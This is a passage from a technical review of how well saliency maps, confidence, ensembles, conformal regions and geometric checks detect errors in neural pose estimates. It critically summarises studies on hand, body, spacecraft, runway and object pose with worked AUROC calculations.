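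Mann and colleagues also masked the 30% of patches with the most attention, which lowered accuracy by 8.2 points for LLaVA and 11.3 for PaliGemma. They conclude that the models depend on the regions they attend to, even though the shape of their attention doesn't reveal errors. This is plausible, but they report no control that masks the same number of other patches, so part of the drop may come from removing almost a third of the image.

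This study applies to gradient saliency only by analogy, because attention weights are not gradients. A patch can receive a lot of attention but hardly affect the answer, because later layers may not use what it contributes. Attention maps and gradient saliency maps also disagreed in the STAR experiments.

Entropy and the number of regions also ignore where the target is, so the null result is a reason for caution about shape scores but does not test the on-target share. The collar example is relevant to both, because the model gave the wrong answer even though its attention was on the right object.

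### What the successful scores have in common

The methods that performed best learned from labelled errors which explanations accompany failure. The attention study gives the clearest evidence that this helps, because the same kind of map gave an AUROC of about 0.50 with a fixed formula and 0.725 with a trained network. However, the occlusion maps of cauliflowers remained uninformative even with labels. The successful methods were also tested under favourable conditions, with cauliflower images from one field and organ segmentations from one set of scans, so neither study shows that a learned score would work elsewhere.

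Without labelled errors, explanation-based scores worked best when something was obviously wrong, such as a patch on the image or a faulty driving network. Ordinary mistakes are harder to find, and VOICE reports only average differences for them.

Where researchers compared explanations with ensembles or internal states, the explanations usually lost. None of these studies tested the on-target share itself.

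## How well does saliency separate accurate from inaccurate pose estimates?

No published study appears to have computed a label-free saliency score for individual pose estimates and compared it with their true errors, whether for robots, drones, spacecraft, people or household objects. Such a test would be easy to run, for example by replacing the keypoint score in Chan's evaluation with the on-target share.

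Researchers who compute saliency maps for pose or motion networks usually only inspect them by eye. *Learning Vision-based Flight in Drone Swarms by Imitation* (2019) shows maps for a network that turns a drone's camera images into velocity commands. The maps highlight the neighbouring drone, but also cluttered parts of the room. *Exploring Self-Attention for Visual Odometry* (2020) applies integrated gradients to networks that estimate a vehicle's motion from its camera. In its examples, the saliency of the proposed network lies on roads and buildings, not on moving objects. Neither study compares the saliency of an estimate with its error.

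### Saliency and joint errors in PoseIG

The nearest thing to a direct test comes from He and colleagues, whose method PoseIG computes saliency maps for the joints of hands and bodies. They summarise each map with three indices. Let $g_i$ be the fraction of the map's total at pixel $i$, $N$ the number of pixels and $\bar g$ the average of $g_i$. Let $m_i$ be 1 inside the mask of the hand or body, which they enlarge by 5 pixels, and 0 elsewhere. The foreground index and diffusion index are

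$$\mathrm{FI}=N\,\frac{\sum_i g_i m_i}{\sum_i m_i},\qquad \mathrm{DI}=100\left(1-\frac{\sum_i\sum_j|g_i-g_j|}{2N^2\,\bar g}\right)$$

The foreground index is the on-target share divided by the mask's share of the image, so an even map scores 1. The diffusion index is 100 for an even map and close to 0 when one pixel has all the saliency. Shuffling the pixels would not change the diffusion index, although He et al. describe it as a measure of spatial range.

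The third index, the locality index, has the same form as the foreground index but replaces the mask with weights that fall off within a few pixels of the joint's true position. It is high when the network uses the pixels right around the joint.

They computed the indices on FreiHand, a set of hand photographs with 21 labelled joints each, and on MS COCO, which has 17 labelled joints per person. From each test set they took the 300 samples on which performance differed most, so the results may not represent ordinary images.

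For the knuckles in FreiHand, most estimates with an error above 15 mm had a very low foreground index, and the range of errors narrowed quickly as the index rose. For the outer joints of the body, such as wrists and ankles, most estimates with an error above 10 pixels had a low locality index. This pattern was clearer for a network that outputs heatmaps than for one that outputs coordinates.

These results describe the failures, but a filter's value also depends on how many accurate estimates have a low index. Suppose 100 of 1,000 estimates fail and 90 of the failures have a low index. If 400 of the 900 accurate estimates also have a low index, the AUROC is only 0.73, and 82% of the estimates the filter rejects are accurate. He and colleagues do not report an AUROC.

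For a network that regresses hand joints in 2D, they also counted how often an estimate's error and foreground index were both in the lowest quarter. If the two were unrelated, this would happen for 6.25% of estimates. It happened for 7.44% of knuckles and 2.7% of other joints, which averages to 3.8% because five of the 21 joints are knuckles. Accurate estimates therefore tended to have more saliency on the hand, but a filter that rejected the quarter of estimates with the lowest foreground index would still have discarded roughly 15% of the most accurate quarter, compared with 25% by chance.

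Even this modest relation may not hold for a label-free score, because PoseIG differentiates a likelihood that depends on the joint's true position. If $d$ is the distance between the estimated and true positions, the gradient is proportional to $d\,e^{-0.3d^2}$, so a step on the path from the blurred image to the sharp one contributes far more to the map when the estimate is close to the truth. If distances are in millimetres and an estimate is 15 mm off at most steps but 12 mm off at one, that step has about 30 billion times the weight of any other. The map of a bad estimate can therefore reflect a single step, while the map of a good one averages over many, which could account for some of the difference in their indices. The locality index also uses the true position to place its weights.

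Image difficulty is another possible explanation. The foreground and locality indices fell and the errors rose when few joints were in view, when most of the body was hidden, or when the person was small. A filter that measured only size or visibility might have caught many of the same failures.

The normal range of an index also depends on the joint and the network. Predictions for hips and shoulders used pixels spread over a wider area than predictions for wrists and ankles did. On hidden joints, two networks that used more of the rest of the body had smaller errors than networks with ordinary heatmaps, so a low locality index did not always indicate a poor estimate. A filter would probably need a separate threshold for each joint and network.

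### A shortcut in the knuckles

In 2D hand pose, the knuckles were the most accurate joints, although they had the lowest foreground index and the highest diffusion index. For the middle finger's knuckle, 16.25% of estimates combined a low error with a low foreground index, 2.6 times the rate expected by chance. In these cases, saliency was concentrated on the background.

He and colleagues suspected the way the training images were prepared. The usual procedure crops the photograph around the hand and then shifts the crop, which can leave black borders. The knuckles are usually near the centre of the crop, so the borders help show where they are.

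To test this, they trained two more networks, one on images shifted before cropping, which avoids the borders, and one on crops with randomly moved centres. They then tested all three networks on the original images and on versions with altered crop centres and scales. The table gives the average error and foreground index for the knuckles:

| Training | Error, original crops | Error, altered crops | Index, original crops | Index, altered crops |
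|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual procedure | 12.46 | 43.89 | 1.75 | 2.28 |
| Shift before cropping | 12.56 | 12.87 | 1.80 | 2.87 |
| Random crop centres | 12.30 | 11.68 | 1.85 | 3.01 |

On the original crops, the three networks were about equally accurate and had almost the same average foreground index, so the index was little help in predicting that one of them would fail on the altered crops.

When that network failed, its error more than tripled, but its index rose from 1.75 to 2.28. A filter with a threshold chosen on the original crops would probably have accepted more estimates as they became worse. The index may have risen because of the change in scale, since a hand that covers less of the image can have a higher share of saliency relative to its area. On the same altered crops, however, the failing network had the lowest index of the three, so the index was more informative when the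 images were the same.

The other joints give another reason not to trust the index. Their saliency was not unusual, and their index averaged 1.81 on the original crops, but their error under the usual procedure rose almost as much, from 15.23 to 41.04.

### Saliency on the wrong joint

Body pose networks sometimes place one joint where another is, such as the left ankle at the left knee. This error, which He et al. call keypoint inversion, accounted for about 16.7% of errors above 10 pixels in a common heatmap network. The saliency for the misplaced joint tended to lie near the joint the network had confused it with. Because that saliency is still on the body, the foreground index cannot reveal the error.

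The locality index can separate accurate from inaccurate ankle estimates if one measures the ankle's saliency around the true position of the knee. Without labels, one could use the predicted position of the knee. But if that prediction is right and the ankle estimate is on the knee, the two estimates nearly coincide, and a program can detect this from the coordinates without using saliency. If the network swaps the left and right knees, their estimates stay apart, and the saliency for each knee may lie exactly where the network placed it, on the wrong leg.

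He and colleagues added a second network that corrects the joints using the known connections between them. It reduced errors such as placing the ankle at the knee by 68.6%, but left-right swaps increased by 12.2%.

### Grouping known errors

*Supporting DNN Safety Analysis and Retraining through Heatmap-based Unsupervised Learning* (Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues, 2020) uses saliency to find out why a network fails. Its method, HUDD, uses layer-wise relevance propagation to compute a map for each test image that the network is known to get wrong. The maps show which units in an internal layer mattered, rather than which pixels. HUDD then groups images with similar maps, and engineers inspect a few images from each group to identify a cause.

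HUDD was tested on networks for monitoring drivers, including one that assigns head poses to nine classes and one that assigns gaze to eight directions. It grouped the head-pose network's 1,580 errors into 17 clusters and the gaze network's 5,371 errors into 16.

Because the images came from simulators, the researchers could check each cluster for a shared setting, such as the angle of the head. The setting had to vary at most half as much within the cluster as among all errors and be close to a value likely to cause mistakes. They found one for 15 of the 17 head-pose clusters. The other two contained faces with visible teeth, which the training images lacked. Saliency maps can therefore separate kinds of error, at least in these networks.

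Some of these causes, such as an angle close to the boundary between two classes, would not exist in pose regression. If the boundary is at 10°, classifying a head turned by 11° as straight is an error, but a pose network that predicted 9° would be only 2° off.

HUDD also comes close to being a filter, because it selects unlabelled images that the network will probably get wrong. It compares the map of a new image with the maps of known errors and assigns the image to the cluster containing the closest map. All the clusters consist of errors, so HUDD also assigns images that the network gets right to one of them. It therefore keeps only the closest images in each cluster. It uses the failure rate on the test set to calculate how many to keep, assuming that the new images have the same failure rate and mix of causes. That assumption would be wrong for a robot that moves from the laboratory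 to a gym.

The evidence for selecting images by saliency is indirect. Retraining the head-pose network with images that HUDD selected raised its accuracy from 44.07% to 68.13%. Two procedures that did not use the maps to select images reached 66.73% and 66.30%, so most of the gain came from retraining on more images, and selecting by saliency added about 1.4 points over the better of the two.

HUDD can't compute the maps for one of its networks without labels. This network predicts the positions of 27 points on a face, and the map explains the point with the largest error, which can only be identified from the true positions. *Black-box Safety Analysis and Retraining of DNNs* (2022), which compares a newer method with HUDD, adds two limitations. HUDD requires access to the network's internals, which companies may not have for software they buy, and comparing maps takes a lot of computation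 for large layers.

### Attacks on a spacecraft's pose network

In *Robust Adversarial Attacks Detection for Deep Learning based Relative Pose Estimation*, Wang, Aouf and colleagues (2023) trained a detector on explanations of a network that estimates a satellite's position and rotation from an approaching spacecraft's camera images. On synthetic test images taken from 10 to 60 metres away, the network's errors averaged 0.49 metres and 0.68°.

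The attack changes every pixel value by a small amount $\epsilon$, adding or subtracting it depending on which increases the network's error. To detect the attack, Wang and colleagues use Shapley values, which divide the difference between an output and its average on reference images among the inputs that produced it. Computing these values for every pixel would take too long, so they are computed for 1,000 internal features that the network has averaged over the image. This gives 1,000 values for each of the network's nine outputs. A second network, trained on 15,000 normal and 15,000 attacked examples, uses these values to decide whether the image has been altered. Because the averaging removes information about position, the values cannot show whether the first network used the satellite or the background.

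On three simulated approaches, the detector's average accuracy was 99.21%. Wang and colleagues report an average of 96.29% on photographs of a model satellite, but their listed results for the five attack strengths average 97.8%. Accuracy on the photographs was lowest, at 90.44%, for the weakest attack ($\epsilon=0.01$). In that test, an attack began with probability 0.2 and then lasted ten frames, so about 71% of the frames were probably under attack, and a detector that flagged every frame would have been right that often.

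A pose estimate from an altered image can still be accurate. In the photographs, the rotation error usually stayed below 1° at every attack strength. In a simulation of the whole approach, the spacecraft still reached its target position under the weakest attack. A filter based on this detector would therefore reject many images whose pose estimates were good enough. It might also accept images that give bad estimates for ordinary reasons, such as glare, because the detector was trained to recognise only this kind of attack.

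The study does not test whether the explanations are necessary. A detector trained directly on the 1,000 features, or on the image, might do as well, since the attack leaves an artificial pattern over the whole picture. Reliance on the background was also not an issue in the photographs, because the researchers blacked out everything around the satellite.

### Explanations for people who check a pose

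A saliency map could also help a person decide whether to accept a pose. *Explainable AI for Collaborative Assessment of 2D/3D Registration Quality* (Cho, Do and colleagues, 2025) tested this for surgery, where a program aligns an X-ray with an earlier 3D scan of the patient. This alignment, called registration, is a pose estimate because it gives the position and orientation of the patient's bones relative to the X-ray machine. Cho and colleagues counted a registration as a failure if selected points on the bone were off by an average of 2 mm or more.

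In this study, a program estimates the pose by searching for the best match between images. Because that program isn't a neural network, the saliency maps explain a separate network, the verifier. The verifier compares the real X-ray with one simulated from the 3D scan at the estimated pose, and decides whether to accept the registration. In leave-one-out tests on five pelvises, the verifier's AUROC averaged 0.85.

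Even with an AUROC of 0.85, the verifier accepted many failed registrations. It correctly accepted 22.6% of all registrations and wrongly accepted 18.8%. It correctly rejected 53.4% and wrongly rejected 5.1%. The failure rate was about 72% among all registrations and 45% among those the verifier accepted.

Five people with engineering backgrounds then judged registrations in three conditions, with 12 cases in each. The cases contained equal numbers of the verifier's four kinds of decision, and Cho and colleagues reweighted the results to match how common each kind was:

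| Who decides | Weighted accuracy |
|---|---|
| Person alone | 55% |
| Person with the verifier's decision | 71% |
| Person with the decision and explanations | 68% |
| Verifier alone | 76% |

The explanations consisted of a Grad-CAM map and a statement of whether the verifier was certain, so the study doesn't show the effect of the map alone. Participants trusted the verifier more when they saw explanations but were not more accurate overall. They often followed the verifier when it was wrong. Rejecting every registration would have been right 72% of the time, and none of the three groups did better than that.

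The sample is too small to show that explanations do harm. If each kind of decision had 15 judgements per condition, each weighted accuracy has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, so the difference between 71% and 68% could easily be due to chance.

### Wrong poses with saliency on the target

Some failures cannot be detected by any score computed from the image and the network. Suppose a plain mug's handle is hidden throughout a 60° range of rotation. All the images in that range look the same, so the network gives them the same pose, saliency map and score. If it predicts the middle of the range and all angles are equally likely, the error is below 5° in one sixth of the cases. No threshold on the score can separate these accurate estimates from the others.

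*Explaining the Ambiguity of Object Detection and 6D Pose From Visual Data* (2018) uses a network that outputs several possible poses for such views. If the poses differ widely, the view is probably ambiguous. This can show the user that the mug's pose is uncertain, whereas a saliency map concentrated on the mug would make the estimate seem reliable.

With front-back flips, the two sides of the object usually do look slightly different. A method can respond only to the object and still fail to use this difference, as in the heading errors Carlotti and colleagues found when they matched the robot against rendered views.

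Errors in depth can also leave the on-target share unchanged. Carlotti and colleagues' network measures how large the robot looks by comparing several rescaled copies of the image. It converts this size to a distance using a constant that they calibrate from one image taken at a known distance. If someone recorded a distance of 1 metre as 1.2 metres, every later estimate would be 20% too large. The estimate's gradients would also be 20% larger at every pixel, leaving the on-target share the same.

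Other failures begin outside the image network. Schneider and colleagues use a classifier to sort the failures of a 3D point alignment method by cause: a bad starting pose, sensor noise or a partly hidden object. On real scenes, it was right 83.83% of the time. None of these causes is reliance on the background, although a partly hidden object may have a lower on-target share because fewer of its pixels are in view.

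### Right poses with saliency on the background

A score based on location can also reject good estimates. In the Linemod study by Govi and colleagues, a filter that required saliency on the glue bottle might have rejected all the estimates on the original images, even though they all counted as correct.

The surface under an object can be a better source of information than the object itself. Suppose a level camera is at height $h$ above a flat floor and the robot touches the floor $y$ pixels below the horizon. The robot's distance is

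$$z=\frac{fh}{y}$$

where $f$ is the focal length in pixels. An error of one pixel in $y$ changes the distance by about $z^2/(fh)$. With a focal length of 600 pixels, a camera height of 30 cm and a distance of 4 metres, this is 9 cm, compared with 13 cm when the network relies on the apparent width of a robot 20 cm wide. If the camera can tilt, the network has to infer the horizon from the room, so saliency on the floor and walls would be a sign that it uses a precise cue.

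This cue fails when the robot stands on something. On a platform 10 cm high, the robot is only 20 cm below the camera, but the network still calculates the distance as if it were 30 cm below, so it estimates 6 metres instead of 4. The saliency on the floor would be the same in both scenes, even though one estimate is accurate and the other is far off. A shadow is a similar cue. It can help show where an object touches the surface, but it changes when the lamp moves.

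In camera localisation, saliency on the surroundings, such as the road and sky in the maps by Kendall and colleagues, is not even suspicious.

The way the map is computed can also cause false alarms. In the worst case of the artificial test by Bin Zaqy and Bent, 72% of the saliency lay on the half of the image that could not affect the predicted direction. A filter that required at least 50% of the saliency to be on the relevant half would probably have rejected most of these estimates. For real photographs of objects, they found that the summed output of a rotation network tended to be less sensitive to changes in rotation for harder poses. A score computed from such a sum might therefore vary with difficulty because of the geometry of the output, even if the network always used the same part of the image.

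### Present errors and changes of scene

Background saliency can still be useful despite these false alarms, because an accurate estimate can be fragile. *Natural State-Prediction Accuracy can Hide Weak Controlled Responsiveness in VLA Readouts* (2026) examines position estimates derived from vision-language-action models. The researchers changed the pixels of the robot and the background but not the target's. In a drawer task, the estimates moved by 11 to 17 mm on average, depending on the model.

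The study also compared ordinary frames with almost the same true position. The true positions differed by 0.1 mm on average, but the estimates from DINOv3, a general image network, differed by 6.4 mm. The surroundings or other details of an image can therefore affect the estimate even when nobody has altered the image. The study does not use saliency, so it can't show whether a low on-target share would have identified the estimates that moved most.

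Suppose a score could perfectly identify which pose estimates rely on the background. In the laboratory, 100 estimates rely on the background and 100 on the target, and 10 in each group fail. The score's AUROC for detecting failures is then 0.5, because both groups fail equally often. In a new room, 60 of the 100 background-reliant estimates fail, compared with 10 of the 100 others, so the AUROC rises to 0.77.

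This score would look worthless if tested only in the laboratory, although it would be useful in the new room. A user who rejected low scores in the laboratory would lose half of the accurate estimates and leave the failure rate at 10%. A low score should therefore be read first as a possible warning of errors if the scene changes, and as a warning of present error only if the background has already changed in a way that affects the estimate.

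### A ceiling on the AUROC

How well the score can find present errors depends on how many of them come from background reliance. Suppose this causes 30% of failures, and the score ranks all of those below every accurate estimate. The other 70% are flips, depth errors and similar mistakes, whose scores look like those of accurate estimates. The score can only guess about them, so

$$\mathrm{AUROC}=0.3\times1+0.7\times0.5=0.65$$

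A more faithful saliency map or a more exact target mask would not raise this figure, because the score already identifies background reliance perfectly. A real score could exceed this figure if it also tracked distance or blur, but the user could measure those without saliency.

False alarms lower the AUROC, which falls to 0.55 if 20% of accurate estimates also rely on the background and get equally low scores. If 300 of 1,000 estimates fail, rejecting every low-scoring estimate would then remove 90 failures and 140 accurate estimates, reducing the failure rate only from 30% to 27%.

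The 30% is an assumption, and the true fraction will vary by network and scene. One could estimate it on labelled images by swapping the background and counting how many inaccurate estimates become accurate. Some blind spots may lower the ceiling less. If a score missed only keypoint inversions, which make up 16.7% of large errors, the ceiling would be 0.92.

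## How does saliency compare with other label-free signals of pose error?

A robot can estimate the reliability of a predicted pose without a saliency map. It can use the confidence its network may already output, compare the prediction with those of other networks, or check whether the pose is geometrically consistent with the image. Even without a direct comparison, the published results for these signals provide a baseline for judging a saliency score, and the errors these signals miss suggest where saliency might help.

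| Signal | What it needs | An error it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Keypoint confidence | Heatmaps | A sharp peak in the wrong place |
| Predicted variance | Training with a probabilistic loss | Errors on unfamiliar images |
| Ensemble | Several trained networks | A mistake that all the networks share |
| Conformal regions | Calibration images with known poses | Larger errors under changed conditions |
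| Reprojection residuals | More keypoint coordinates than pose unknowns | Keypoints that have all moved together |
| Render-and-compare | A 3D model of the object | A wrong pose with nearly the right outline |
| Density model | Training data from familiar places | An ordinary error in a familiar place |
| On-target share | Gradients and a target mask | A wrong pose computed from the right pixels |

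### Confidence, predicted variance and ensembles

In a keypoint network, the height of each heatmap's peak serves as a confidence score that takes no extra computation. *EndoSERV* (2026) describes a navigation system for robots inside hollow organs. The system filters its pose estimates by a learned confidence score. Discarding the least confident 10% lowered the trajectory error from 6.22 to 5.81, nearly half of the improvement from discarding 40%, which lowered it to 5.37.

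A network can also learn to predict the size of its own error. For each keypoint coordinate it outputs a position $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$, and training minimises

$$\frac{(y-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}+\log\sigma$$

where $y$ is the true coordinate. If the error is 4 pixels, the loss is 8 for $\sigma=1$, 1.9 for $\sigma=4$ and 2.8 for $\sigma=16$, so the network does best when $\sigma$ matches the error. Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, trained a network this way to find the four corners of a runway. Its standard deviations were typically about 1 pixel and would have had to be about 20% larger to match the errors on validation images. They warn that on unfamiliar images such a network can be very confident and badly wrong.

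An ensemble instead measures how much several networks disagree. In *Uncertainty Quantification with Deep Ensembles for 6D Object Pose Estimation*, Wursthorn, Hillemann and Ulrich (2024) trained ten copies of SurfEmb, a method that matches pixels to points on the object's surface and then solves for the pose. Each copy started from different random weights, because networks with different starting points tend to settle on different solutions. They use the spread of the ten poses as the measure of uncertainty. For symmetric objects, two equally good estimates can be 180° apart, so before measuring the spread, they align every pose with the highest-scoring one, using the object's known symmetries.

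The members may also disagree about an ambiguous view, such as the mug with a hidden handle. But they all receive the same image, so glare can cause errors in all of them. *Event-RGB Fusion for Spacecraft Pose Estimation Under Harsh Lighting* (Jawaid, Märtens and Chin, 2025) adds a second camera that records changes in brightness and works better in extreme light. The system checks whether the poses from the two cameras agree and estimates each network's uncertainty with Monte Carlo dropout. The second camera is useful because it fails in different conditions, such as when the satellite barely moves, but it adds hardware, including a prism that gives both cameras the same view.

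### Conformal keypoint regions

Yang and Pavone (2023), in *Object Pose Estimation with Statistical Guarantees*, turn heatmaps into regions that contain the true keypoints with a chosen probability. Let $q_k$ be the predicted position of keypoint $k$, $p_k$ the heatmap's probability there and $y_k$ the true position. The error score of a calibration image is

$$s=\max_k\; p_k\lVert y_k-q_k\rVert$$

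so the score is highest when the network is confidently wrong. The calibration scores determine a threshold $\tau$, and the region for each keypoint in a new image is a disk of radius $\tau/p_k$. With $\tau=0.6$, a keypoint with probability 0.2 gets a radius of 3 pixels and one with probability 0.05 gets a radius of 12.

The method then takes the set of all poses that would put every keypoint inside its disk. If the disks contain all the true keypoints, this set contains the true pose, so a 90% guarantee for the disks is also a 90% guarantee for the pose. Chenni and colleagues note that sometimes no pose fits all the disks, which is itself a warning.

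Chan objects that guarantees for individual keypoints do not carry over to the pose. The objection holds for methods that calibrate each keypoint separately, as *Uncertainty Quantification for Visual Object Pose Estimation* (2025) does. If each region contains its true keypoint 90% of the time, all the regions may be right at once less often than that. Separate intervals for each coordinate of a pose have the same problem. Yang and Pavone avoid it by taking the maximum over keypoints.

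A filter still has to derive a score from the regions, for example from how much the poses inside them vary.

### Checking the pose against the keypoints and the image

Four runway corners give eight image coordinates, but a pose has only six unknowns. The two spare numbers allow a check that satellite navigation receivers use in a similar form to detect a faulty satellite. Valentin and colleagues find the pose that best fits the predicted corners, project the known runway through the camera at that pose, and measure the remaining gaps. If $r_i$ is the gap in coordinate $i$ and $\sigma_i$ its predicted standard deviation, the test statistic is essentially

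$$T=\sum_{i=1}^{8}\frac{r_i^2}{\sigma_i^2}$$

When the errors are independent and normally distributed with the predicted sizes, $T$ follows a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom. A threshold of 9.2 then gives false alarms on 1% of images. (The published pseudocode compares the threshold with the chi-squared density, which would reject the consistent predictions. The cumulative probability would match the description in the text.)

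They had seen the network place the far end of a runway 184 metres too close. To test the check, they shifted the far corners by the same distance in all the validation images, and the resulting values of $T$ were clearly separated from the normal ones. The test covers only one large artificial error, so it doesn't measure how often the check detects the network's own mistakes.

With only two spare numbers, the check can't detect every error. If all four corners shift 5 pixels to the right, a slight camera rotation accounts for the shift almost perfectly, so $T$ stays near zero. Valentin and colleagues note that the check detects less as the corner errors become more correlated, and that it cannot detect perfectly correlated errors at all.

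Render-and-compare methods draw the object's 3D model at the estimated pose and measure how much the drawing differs from the image. In Chan's version, a general segmentation model outlines the object in the photograph, and the program measures the distance between this outline and the rendered one. This can reveal an error that moved all the keypoints together. It works less well when the wrong pose looks similar in outline to the correct one, as with many front-back flips, or when the segmentation is poor.

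### Meta Pose

Chan compared several of these signals on the same object poses. The detector, Meta Pose, is a logistic regression that predicts whether the rotation error exceeds a limit. Its main version has three groups of inputs:

- the distances between all pairs of predicted keypoints, multiplied by the object's estimated distance
- the gap between each predicted keypoint and its position when projected from the estimated pose
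- the uncertainty of each keypoint, defined as one minus its confidence

A fuller version adds the outline comparison and keypoints that the same network finds in a rendered image of the object.

The test used Linemod-Occluded. In each of five runs, the regression was trained on 20% of the images (about 243) and tested on the other 80%. The table gives the average AUROC over the eight objects. The times include pose estimation, and the hardware is not stated.

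| Method | AUROC, limit 5° | AUROC, limit 10° | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum keypoint uncertainty | 66.3% | 79.6% | 330 ms |
| Conformal regions | 71.2% | 81.9% | 2,030 ms |
| All keypoint uncertainties, in a regression | 79.8% | 88.5% | not reported |
| Meta Pose | 83.0% | 90.5% | 374 ms |
| Meta Pose with rendering and outlines | 82.7% | 91.0% | 1,220 ms |

At the 5° limit, Meta Pose is 16.8 points better than the maximum keypoint uncertainty. Fitting a regression to the individual keypoint uncertainties accounts for 13.5 of those points. The geometry adds another 3.2 points at 5°, but only 2.0 at 10°.

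The conformal method also used a regression, so a lack of fitting does not explain its lower result. For each image, Chan drew 50 poses from the regions and reduced them to the mean, variance and maximum of their rotation from the estimate. These numbers don't show which keypoint was uncertain, which the other regression may have used. The conformal method still did slightly better than Meta Pose on the drill (87.3% against 85.9% at 5°), but on the duck it reached only 54.1%, close to guessing.

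The labelled set that Meta Pose needs can be small. At the 5° limit, its results barely changed when the share of images used for fitting fell from 50% to 10%. At 10°, where failures are rarer, the AUPRC dropped by about 5 points. The drill had only 43 failures at that limit, so 20% of its images would contain about nine.

Some of its success may also be specific to this dataset. All the images show one arrangement of objects, and the distances between keypoints in the image change with the viewing angle, so the regression could learn from these distances which views fail because another object is in the way. Pairwise distances alone reached 78.6% at the 5° limit, but it is unclear how much of this would remain in another scene.

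Occlusion is a useful baseline. At the 10° limit, 9% of estimates failed when less than a fifth of the object was hidden, and 91% failed when at least four fifths were. Chan's failure rates in five such bands imply that the amount of occlusion alone would give an AUROC of about 77% at 10° and 64% at 5° with all objects pooled. This is not far below the AUROC for maximum keypoint uncertainty, but it relies on the true occlusion, which a filter would have to estimate. The on-target share also tends to fall when something hides the target, so a saliency score could do fairly well on this dataset without showing whether the model relies on the background.

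### Density models for direct regression

A network that outputs a pose directly has no keypoints to compare. Zangeneh, Dekel and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Epistemic Uncertainty in Absolute Pose Regression*, address this for camera localisation by asking whether an image and its estimated pose fit the training data. Their model has a decoder, which turns an image $x$ and a random vector $z$ into a pose, and an encoder, which turns a pose into a distribution $q$ over vectors. For an estimate $\hat y$, they draw $M$ vectors $z_j$ from $q(z\mid\hat y)$ and compute

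$$\log p(\hat y\mid x)\approx\log\frac1M\sum_{j=1}^{M}\frac{p(\hat y\mid z_j,x)\,p(z_j)}{q(z_j\mid\hat y)}$$

The factor $p(\hat y\mid z_j,x)$ is large when the decoder maps $z_j$ back to a pose close to $\hat y$. Training makes the encoder and decoder consistent with each other on the training data, so a low value suggests that the image is unlike the training images.

They compared this score with three others on 18 indoor and outdoor scenes. The table shows the average rank correlation between each uncertainty and the true error, where 1 would be perfect:

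| Uncertainty measure | Position error | Rotation error |
|---|---|---|
| Dropout inside the network, 100 runs | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Dropout on the image's pixels, 100 runs | 0.31 | 0.37 |
| Dissimilarity to training images | 0.39 | 0.32 |
| Density model | 0.45 | 0.35 |

None of these is a strong signal, and their performance varies widely between scenes. In one outdoor scene, the density model's correlations were 0.06 and −0.17, while dropout inside the network, the worst method on average, reached 0.64 and 0.76. A method that works well in one scene could easily do poorly in another.

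When the camera left the mapped route, the density model's uncertainty rose with the position error up to a point and then levelled off. Removing estimates more than 50 metres off raised the correlation between the two from 0.62 to 0.75. The levelling off matters little for a filter, which should reject a 60-metre error as readily as a 100-metre one.

### Presence is not accuracy

Some monitors with high scores detect whether the target is in view, which is an easier problem. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026) monitor the internal features of a vision transformer that locates runway corners. They represent the vector for each image patch as a combination of a few of 512 learned directions, or "atoms". They classify an atom as content if it is active about equally often in images from four sources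 (a flight simulator and three kinds of satellite-based imagery), and as style if it is active mostly in some of them. Content atoms tended to respond to things like runway markings and edges.

The monitor is a logistic regression on which atoms are active. Using only 34 atoms, it separated image crops that contained the runway from crops with all four corners outside the frame, with an AUROC of 96%. But a crop that contains the whole runway can still lead to a bad pose, since an error of more than 2 pixels in a corner can shift the aircraft's estimated position by hundreds of metres. The study does not test whether the monitor detects such errors.

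Valentin and colleagues measured how much of the network's output depends on content atoms, a measure roughly analogous to the on-target share. It was 82% for a network that started from pretrained weights and 80% for one trained from scratch, a difference within the variation between runs. The median corner error was 1.9 pixels for the pretrained network and 3.2 pixels for the other, so relying on the right kind of feature did not make the two equally accurate.

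The robot study by Carlotti and colleagues compares two ways to tell from one network's outputs whether another robot is visible. The network learns to find the other robot by predicting which of that robot's four LEDs are on. It also outputs a localisation map whose values sum to 1. The highest value in this map gave an AUROC of 83.4%, while the network's confidence in its LED predictions gave 97.2%. This confidence is high when the predicted probability that an LED is on is near 0 or 1, and low when it is near 0.5.

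Carlotti and colleagues attribute the difference to the normalisation. When no robot is in view, the map must still add up to 1, so normalisation can turn noise into a convincing peak. The LED predictions can stay near 0.5. Both figures are for detecting whether a robot is present, not for detecting pose error, but the explanation also applies to saliency scores. The on-target share divides by the total saliency, so a map of faint noise can have the same share as a map with a strong response to the robot. Using the total saliency as a second score would preserve this difference in strength.

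### Where saliency could add information

Saliency seems most likely to help with confident errors that come from a shortcut. Suppose a keypoint network has learned to locate the Linemod ape from the marker board, and someone turns the ape without turning the board. The predicted keypoints stay aligned with the board and still form a possible view of the ape, so the reprojection residuals are small. The heatmap peaks can be sharp because the markers are clear, which also makes the conformal regions small. An ensemble may agree on the wrong pose, since all its members learned from the same images. The saliency map could reveal the problem by highlighting the board.

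Render-and-compare might also catch this error, because the ape's outline no longer matches the estimate. Saliency would matter most when there is no 3D model, or when the wrong pose has nearly the right outline. The saliency map also has to be faithful, which is doubtful for a board of redundant markers.

Saliency is also promising for methods that regress pose directly, because they give no keypoint residuals to check. This holds when the target is an object such as the robot, but not for camera localisation, which has no target to separate from the background.

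### Testing whether saliency adds anything

A saliency score could have a respectable AUROC on its own and still add nothing to the signals a system already has. A better test is to fit two detectors on the same labelled images. The first uses the existing signals, such as keypoint uncertainties, residuals or ensemble spread, along with mask area and estimated distance. The second adds the saliency score. If saliency helps, the second detector should have a higher AUROC on new recordings and leave fewer failures among the accepted predictions at the same coverage, with thresholds chosen on other images.

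The saliency map needs a control, such as computing the same share from an edge map of the image. If this improves the first detector just as much, the benefit comes from the image and the mask, and the backward passes are unnecessary.

The choice of images for fitting the regression matters more than it does for Meta Pose. Where a shortcut works, background saliency does not correlate with errors, so the regression would give it little or no weight. The detector would then make little or no use of background saliency in a room where the shortcut fails, even though it would indicate errors there. The labelled images should therefore include some in which the background cue is wrong, for example with the target pasted into another scene at its original pose.

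Combining monitors can also catch more failures simply by rejecting more images, without adding information. Dario and colleagues combined three monitors for runway detection, which check the aircraft's position, the image's properties and the network's internal features. Together they caught about half of all failures, which the researchers take as evidence that the monitors complement each other. But the combination also wrongly rejected 31% of all images.

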